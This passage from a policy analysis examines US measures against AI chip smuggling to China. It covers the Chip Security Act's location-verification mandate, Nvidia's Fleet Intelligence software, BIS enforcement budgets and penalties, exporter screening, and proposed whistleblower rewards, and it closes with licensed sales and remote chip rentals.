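Members of Congress had taken up the idea before the June 2025 paper appeared. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, was planning a bill that would give the Commerce Department six months to write rules requiring the technology. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May. A Senate version was introduced the week before. Grunewald and Fist write that the legislation would require location verification for restricted chips within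 six months, and would require exporters to tell BIS if a chip stopped confirming that it was outside the countries of concern. The legislation is close to their own proposal but adds a legal duty and a deadline.

The bill has since become looser. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The requirement applies "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

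Signal-based tracking is now only one option. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the others as facility inspections and company attestations. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter, has said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", but Commerce could comply with the March text by choosing inspections, without tagging any chips.

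The audits also differ from those Fist and Grunewald proposed in 2023, in which BIS would choose chips at random and give little notice. The bill refers to "periodic" audits or inventories at the buyer's site. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, and the display in the Malaysian data centre suggests this is a real problem. The quoted wording allows Commerce to make the audits random but doesn't require it.

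The bill contains protections for chip owners. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft excludes consumer hardware and prohibits features that would weaken a chip's cybersecurity or disable it without due process. It delays more intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down remotely, until after a feasibility study.

Chip companies still opposed the tracking mandates. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The physics of signal delay is not new, and Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks the location of the AI chips in its own data centres. But Google has no reason to fake the location of its own chips. The association has a stronger case if it means that nobody has tried the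 method on chips all over the world whose owners may want to cheat.

Foster says that Nvidia was more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on 12 November 2026, that the company's representatives "never put anything in writing" but reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) and Newsroom America both include the quotations. Foster co-sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in this version of events. Nvidia did not answer the magazine's questions about it.

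The bill may soon become law as part of the annual defence authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported on 10 November that three chip measures were candidates for the fiscal 2027 act. The other two would restrict sales of Blackwell-class chips and of chip-making equipment. Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), an article on a small technology site, that House and Senate leaders have agreed to include all three. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December.

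Congress had not passed the act by 5 December, and agreement among leaders does not guarantee the final wording. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a different chip measure from the defence act.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning foreign companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. It said customers could use the software to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

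Fleet Intelligence began in 2025 as a free tool for managing large numbers of GPUs. It shows operators where their machines are, monitors their condition and uses cryptography to check that they are genuine and unaltered. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location from server data and signal delay, which is close to what Grunewald and Fist proposed. The announcement weakens the industry association's claim that tracking may be infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate.

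How much smuggling it will prevent depends on details that Nvidia has not published. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia's statement gives no starting date, list of chips or penalty for refusing. Voltgrid also relays a report that the cryptographic check works only on Blackwell chips and the later Vera Rubin generation. If so, the check would not cover the H100s and H200s that made up much of the earlier trade. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, while Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000.

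Some sellers would accept tracking if it sped up their sales. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new licence rules were "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed background checks. He said his company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped get exports approved. BIS would have to decide how much weight to give such a promise, and whether to accept data from a tool that the seller of the chips designed.

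The requirement targets companies that could serve as fronts. A cloud provider that sent half its GPUs to China would have to explain why those GPUs had stopped reporting. The requirement does not cover a shell company that buys a few servers from a distributor and never claims to be a cloud provider, although Grunewald and Fist thought that most of the chips smuggled in 2024 went through such companies.

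## What would Commerce need to enforce the rules?

Registers and location checks produce leads that Commerce Department staff have to follow up. In 2024 BIS had a budget of $191 million for all the products it controls. Grunewald and Fist estimated that about $55 million of this was for enforcement. They counted six export control officers doing BIS's checks and investigations across East, South and Southeast Asia. In May 2024 BIS reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on its staff.

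The $55 million figure is probably too low. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) show $86 million and 247 positions for export enforcement in fiscal 2024. The paper probably used only the $54.7 million of this that counts as defence spending. Even with the larger budget, the average agent had 26 cases and another 19 leads.

Grunewald and Fist compare BIS's enforcement money with what smugglers earn. They assume 100,000 chips a year, a list price of about $30,000 and a markup of 30 percent:

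100,000 × $30,000 × 0.3 = $900 million a year

That is about 16 times $55 million, or about 10 times $86 million. If smugglers moved only 15,000 chips, they would still make $135 million. These figures are gross profit, before smugglers pay for brokers, freight and data-centre rent. Smugglers also don't pool their earnings to evade BIS. Even so, they earn enough to replace a shell company whenever investigators expose one.

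### Two requests for money

In a 2023 CNAS paper, Fist and Grunewald asked Congress for about $57 million more a year. Between $10 million and $12 million would pay for the chip registry and random inspections. The other $45 million would modernise BIS's enforcement, following recommendations from CSIS.

In 2025 they endorsed the White House's request for fiscal 2026, which they gave as $313 million, an increase of $122 million. The budget BIS submitted to Congress asked for $303 million. Nearly all of the increase, $106 million, was for 226 more enforcement positions, including enough officers to more than double BIS's presence abroad. Unlike the 2023 plan, which would mainly have paid for data and a new way of checking chips, the 2025 request was mainly for investigators.

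Congress granted $235 million, which was $44 million more than before but less than either proposal (House Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*). The House Appropriations Committee's earlier bill had offered the full $303 million (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025), while the Senate committee had approved only $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). President Trump signed the final act into law on 23 January 2026 (McPherson, for the law firm Barnes Richardson, 2026).

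The administration then requested much more for fiscal 2027, $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. The money would also raise the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65, according to Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). Those figures are worldwide, so they are not comparable with the six officers in Asia.

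| | Total budget | Export enforcement | Enforcement positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | $191 million | $86 million | 247 |
| Fiscal 2026, requested | $303 million | $192 million | 473 |
| Fiscal 2026, enacted | $235 million | $122 million | 299 |
| Fiscal 2027, requested | $450 million | $301 million | 669 |

The House Appropriations Committee included the full $450 million in its fiscal 2027 bill. It approved the bill 32 to 28 in May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026), but a committee vote does not release any money.

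### Would the increase pay for itself?

Grunewald and Fist argue that the 2025 increase would pay for itself if it led to civil penalties for 2,100 smuggled H100s a year, less than 2 percent of the number they think smugglers moved in 2024. Fines go to the Treasury, so the government as a whole would break even, though BIS would not get the money back.

BIS would have to collect about $58,000 per chip for 2,100 chips to cover $122 million. The law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, or $60,000 for a $30,000 chip. The calculation therefore holds only if BIS imposes nearly the maximum penalty every time and the offender pays.

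The paper's own precedent suggests a lower figure. In 2023, BIS fined Seagate $300 million for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion worth of hard drives, or roughly 27 percent of their value. At that rate, BIS would collect about $8,000 per H100. It would need penalties on about 15,000 chips a year to cover the $122 million, or about 5,400 to cover the $44 million that Congress actually added.

Kessler testified that BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, more than its whole budget. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also cited fines as a reason to hire agents, telling a House subcommittee that the agents' fines bring in "way, way more revenue", according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

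But BIS had the same $191 million budget in fiscal 2024 and 2025, so more funding did not cause the jump. Also, only one of the cases Kessler listed involved AI chips, and it was a criminal indictment of three people. Among the others, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chip-making equipment, Cadence paid $95 million over chip-design software, and Bosch settled for $36 million over electronics and automotive software. All three are large companies with business in the United States.

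Fines also vary widely by year, from $2.4 million to more than $1 billion since fiscal 2011, with a median of $29 million, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a policy brief from Grunewald's institute, IAPS. In a median year, BIS's export penalties would not cover the $44 million increase. One large case against a server maker might cover it for several years, but fines on shell companies in Malaysia probably would not, because BIS would struggle to collect them.

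### Why sellers don't look harder

BIS relies on exporters to screen their buyers, but the law gives exporters little reason to do it thoroughly. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the chip controls, a company commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that the company knew about the violation, but Grunewald and Fist write that it is reportedly reluctant to do so. A seller is fairly safe if it does only the minimum, and if it investigates further it may find something it has to act on.

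In December 2024, staff of a Senate investigations subcommittee recommended that BIS charge companies with "knowing" violations if they failed to investigate warning signs and the goods were then diverted. The export regulations already leave room for this because they define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, which BIS can infer from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

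Members of Congress have since made much the same accusation against Nvidia, accusing Jensen Huang on 1 December 2026 of "willful blindness" to national security concerns (Schifrin 2026, *'Willful blindness'*). Huang repeatedly denied knowing about key aspects of the business or having a role in critical vetting. A Republican senator has demanded the letters that would show what Commerce told Nvidia (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). If they contained specific warnings about Megaspeed, Nvidia would find it harder to argue that it did not know.

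Sellers have some commercial reason to prevent smuggling. Nvidia has said illicit trade is a burden on its business. Grunewald and Fist warned in 2025 that widespread smuggling could lead BIS to extend its restrictions to the countries that smugglers use, and the November 2026 licence rules did so for several of those countries. But such rules also hurt sellers who screened carefully, so no single distributor gains much by turning away a suspicious customer.

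### What better screening would involve

The 2023 proposal would make screening a legal condition of large sales. BIS would require a licence or a report for high-volume chip exports, and would normally approve them if the exporter took certain steps. These might include visiting the final user's premises before or after shipment, having staff in the United States approve the sale, and requiring the buyer by contract to get a BIS licence before reselling. To save work, BIS could approve a customer once and then allow unlimited exports to it.

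The 2025 paper relies more on voluntary action. Nvidia and other exporters would write detailed screening plans and share them in confidence with BIS and congressional committees. BIS would periodically verify that the exporters were following their plans, and could examine records of past customer checks. Nvidia would also hold its distributors to the same standards and refuse to supply those that fell short.

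The Semiconductor Industry Association says some of its members already verify customers' addresses, ban resale by contract, audit distributors' sales data and let employees report smuggling anonymously. It did not say which companies take which steps, so outsiders can't judge how common each step is.

Nvidia should be able to afford the cost, since it spent $4.4 billion on sales and administration in fiscal 2024, more than 20 times BIS's budget. Small distributors have less to spend, and they are closer to the point where Grunewald and Fist think most chips disappear.

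### A joint team with the intelligence agencies

Because BIS has so few people abroad, Grunewald and Fist want US intelligence agencies to do more of the search for chip smugglers. These agencies have long tracked drug traffickers and nuclear suppliers. They could map smuggling networks and their finances, estimate how many chips pass through each country, and warn BIS of a diversion before it happens.

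The paper proposes two administrative steps. First, the Director of National Intelligence would make export enforcement a top priority in the framework that guides what intelligence agencies collect. Then the director and the Secretary of Commerce would set up a joint team of BIS enforcement staff and intelligence analysts, perhaps within an existing export-enforcement centre. BIS would declassify some of the team's findings so that companies could act on them.

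BIS already has an Information Triage Unit that receives intelligence, but it mainly helps with licence applications. Now that buyers in Malaysia and Singapore need licences, the unit could expose some front companies before they receive any chips. Commerce would still need a joint team to trace chips already sold, and that team would have to compete with other intelligence priorities for analysts.

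### Paying people to report violations

Grunewald and Fist also want Commerce to get information from people inside the trade. They recommend giving anyone whose report leads to a penalty between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. They base this on a programme that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, has run since 2011. The SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Grunewald and Fist divide that sum by the highest and lowest award rates to estimate that the reports helped bring in between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties.

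The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar programme at BIS. According to the IAPS brief, the bill would:

- pay awards of 10 to 30 percent when original information leads to a penalty above $1 million
- let people report anonymously and protect them from retaliation by their employers
- give BIS 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if it is, require a formal investigation
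- pay for the programme from a fund made up of export penalties

Foreigners could also claim awards, which matters because most violations happen abroad. If an informer had exposed the $120 million Malaysian order, the maximum penalty would have been $240 million and the award between $24 million and $72 million. But if BIS could fine only the shell company and it had no assets, the informer would get nothing.

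IAPS acknowledges that penalties are harder to enforce against a company without a US presence, sometimes requiring diplomacy, and that small resellers may be unable to pay. But it argues that major server builders and distributors are typically based in the United States, and that many foreign firms have American assets, customers or banks. BIS's record of fines supports this. The programme would therefore work best when a supplier broke the rules. An employee who saw colleagues helping a smuggler, as prosecutors allege happened at Supermicro, could expect a large award, and so would have much more reason to come forward than a clerk at a Malaysian shell company.

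Some people report without any promise of payment. IAPS notes that the Singapore arrests followed an anonymous tip and takes this as a sign that insiders are willing to talk.

More tips could also overwhelm agents who already have 26 cases each. IAPS expects insiders' reports to contain better evidence than ordinary leads, and says BIS could spend part of the fund on investigating those reports. IAPS opposes letting BIS use the fund for general enforcement, because the agency might then seek unjust fines to raise money. It also expects the fund to take a year or two to build up.

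Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the bill in April 2025, and a House version followed in December. IAPS listed no further progress in early 2026. In July 2025, Senate appropriators endorsed a proposal urging BIS to create whistleblower rewards, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). The fiscal 2026 spending text published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) lets BIS pay informers from its budget. This is weaker than the bill, which would set awards at 10 to 30 percent of the penalty.

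Grunewald and Fist would go further and allow *qui tam* lawsuits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of any money recovered. The Justice Department could take over the case, but if it declined, the person could continue alone. The False Claims Act already allows such suits against people who defraud the government. In fiscal 2022, *qui tam* suits made up about 70 percent of cases under that law and brought in about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion recovered.

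These lawsuits could proceed even if BIS had no agent free to investigate. But private plaintiffs may find export cases harder to win than fraud cases. In a fraud case, the government has records of what it paid, while the evidence that a server reached China may be in a Malaysian warehouse or a Chinese data centre.

### Legal sales and rented chips

A wider objection is that better enforcement can't hold China back if Chinese companies can buy advanced chips legally or rent them abroad. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that BIS had approved more than 879,000 AI chips from Nvidia and AMD for China, out of 3.4 million requested. The approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

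That is more than six times the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because approved chips have not necessarily been delivered and the total may include weaker chips. In April 2026 Lutnick said that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. If most of the approved chips are H200s and Nvidia delivers them, they would add more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

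Renting chips in other countries avoids the need to smuggle them into China. Senator Tim Scott opened the December hearing by citing reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and he called this unacceptable (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). More agents and informers can't stop rentals that the rules allow, so Congress or BIS would have to change the rules.

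Grunewald and Fist argue that the export controls constrain China even though some chips get through. They cite DeepSeek's founder, who said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on chips, not a lack of money. Legal sales would ease the chip shortage, but the US government can choose which chips to license and can stop approving sales. It has no such control over smuggling, which also brings in Blackwell chips that Chinese companies cannot legally buy.

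IFP has dealt with legal sales separately, in *The H20 Problem* (April 2025), *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (October 2025) and *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (December 2025).

Legal sales also give BIS more to enforce. Once licensed H200s are in China, banned servers there are harder to recognise, and BIS has to check that the licensed chips stay with the approved buyers. The House committee says some of Nvidia's licence requests relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to supply Chinese customers. If the committee is right, BIS will need to investigate some of the same companies over both licensed and smuggled chips.
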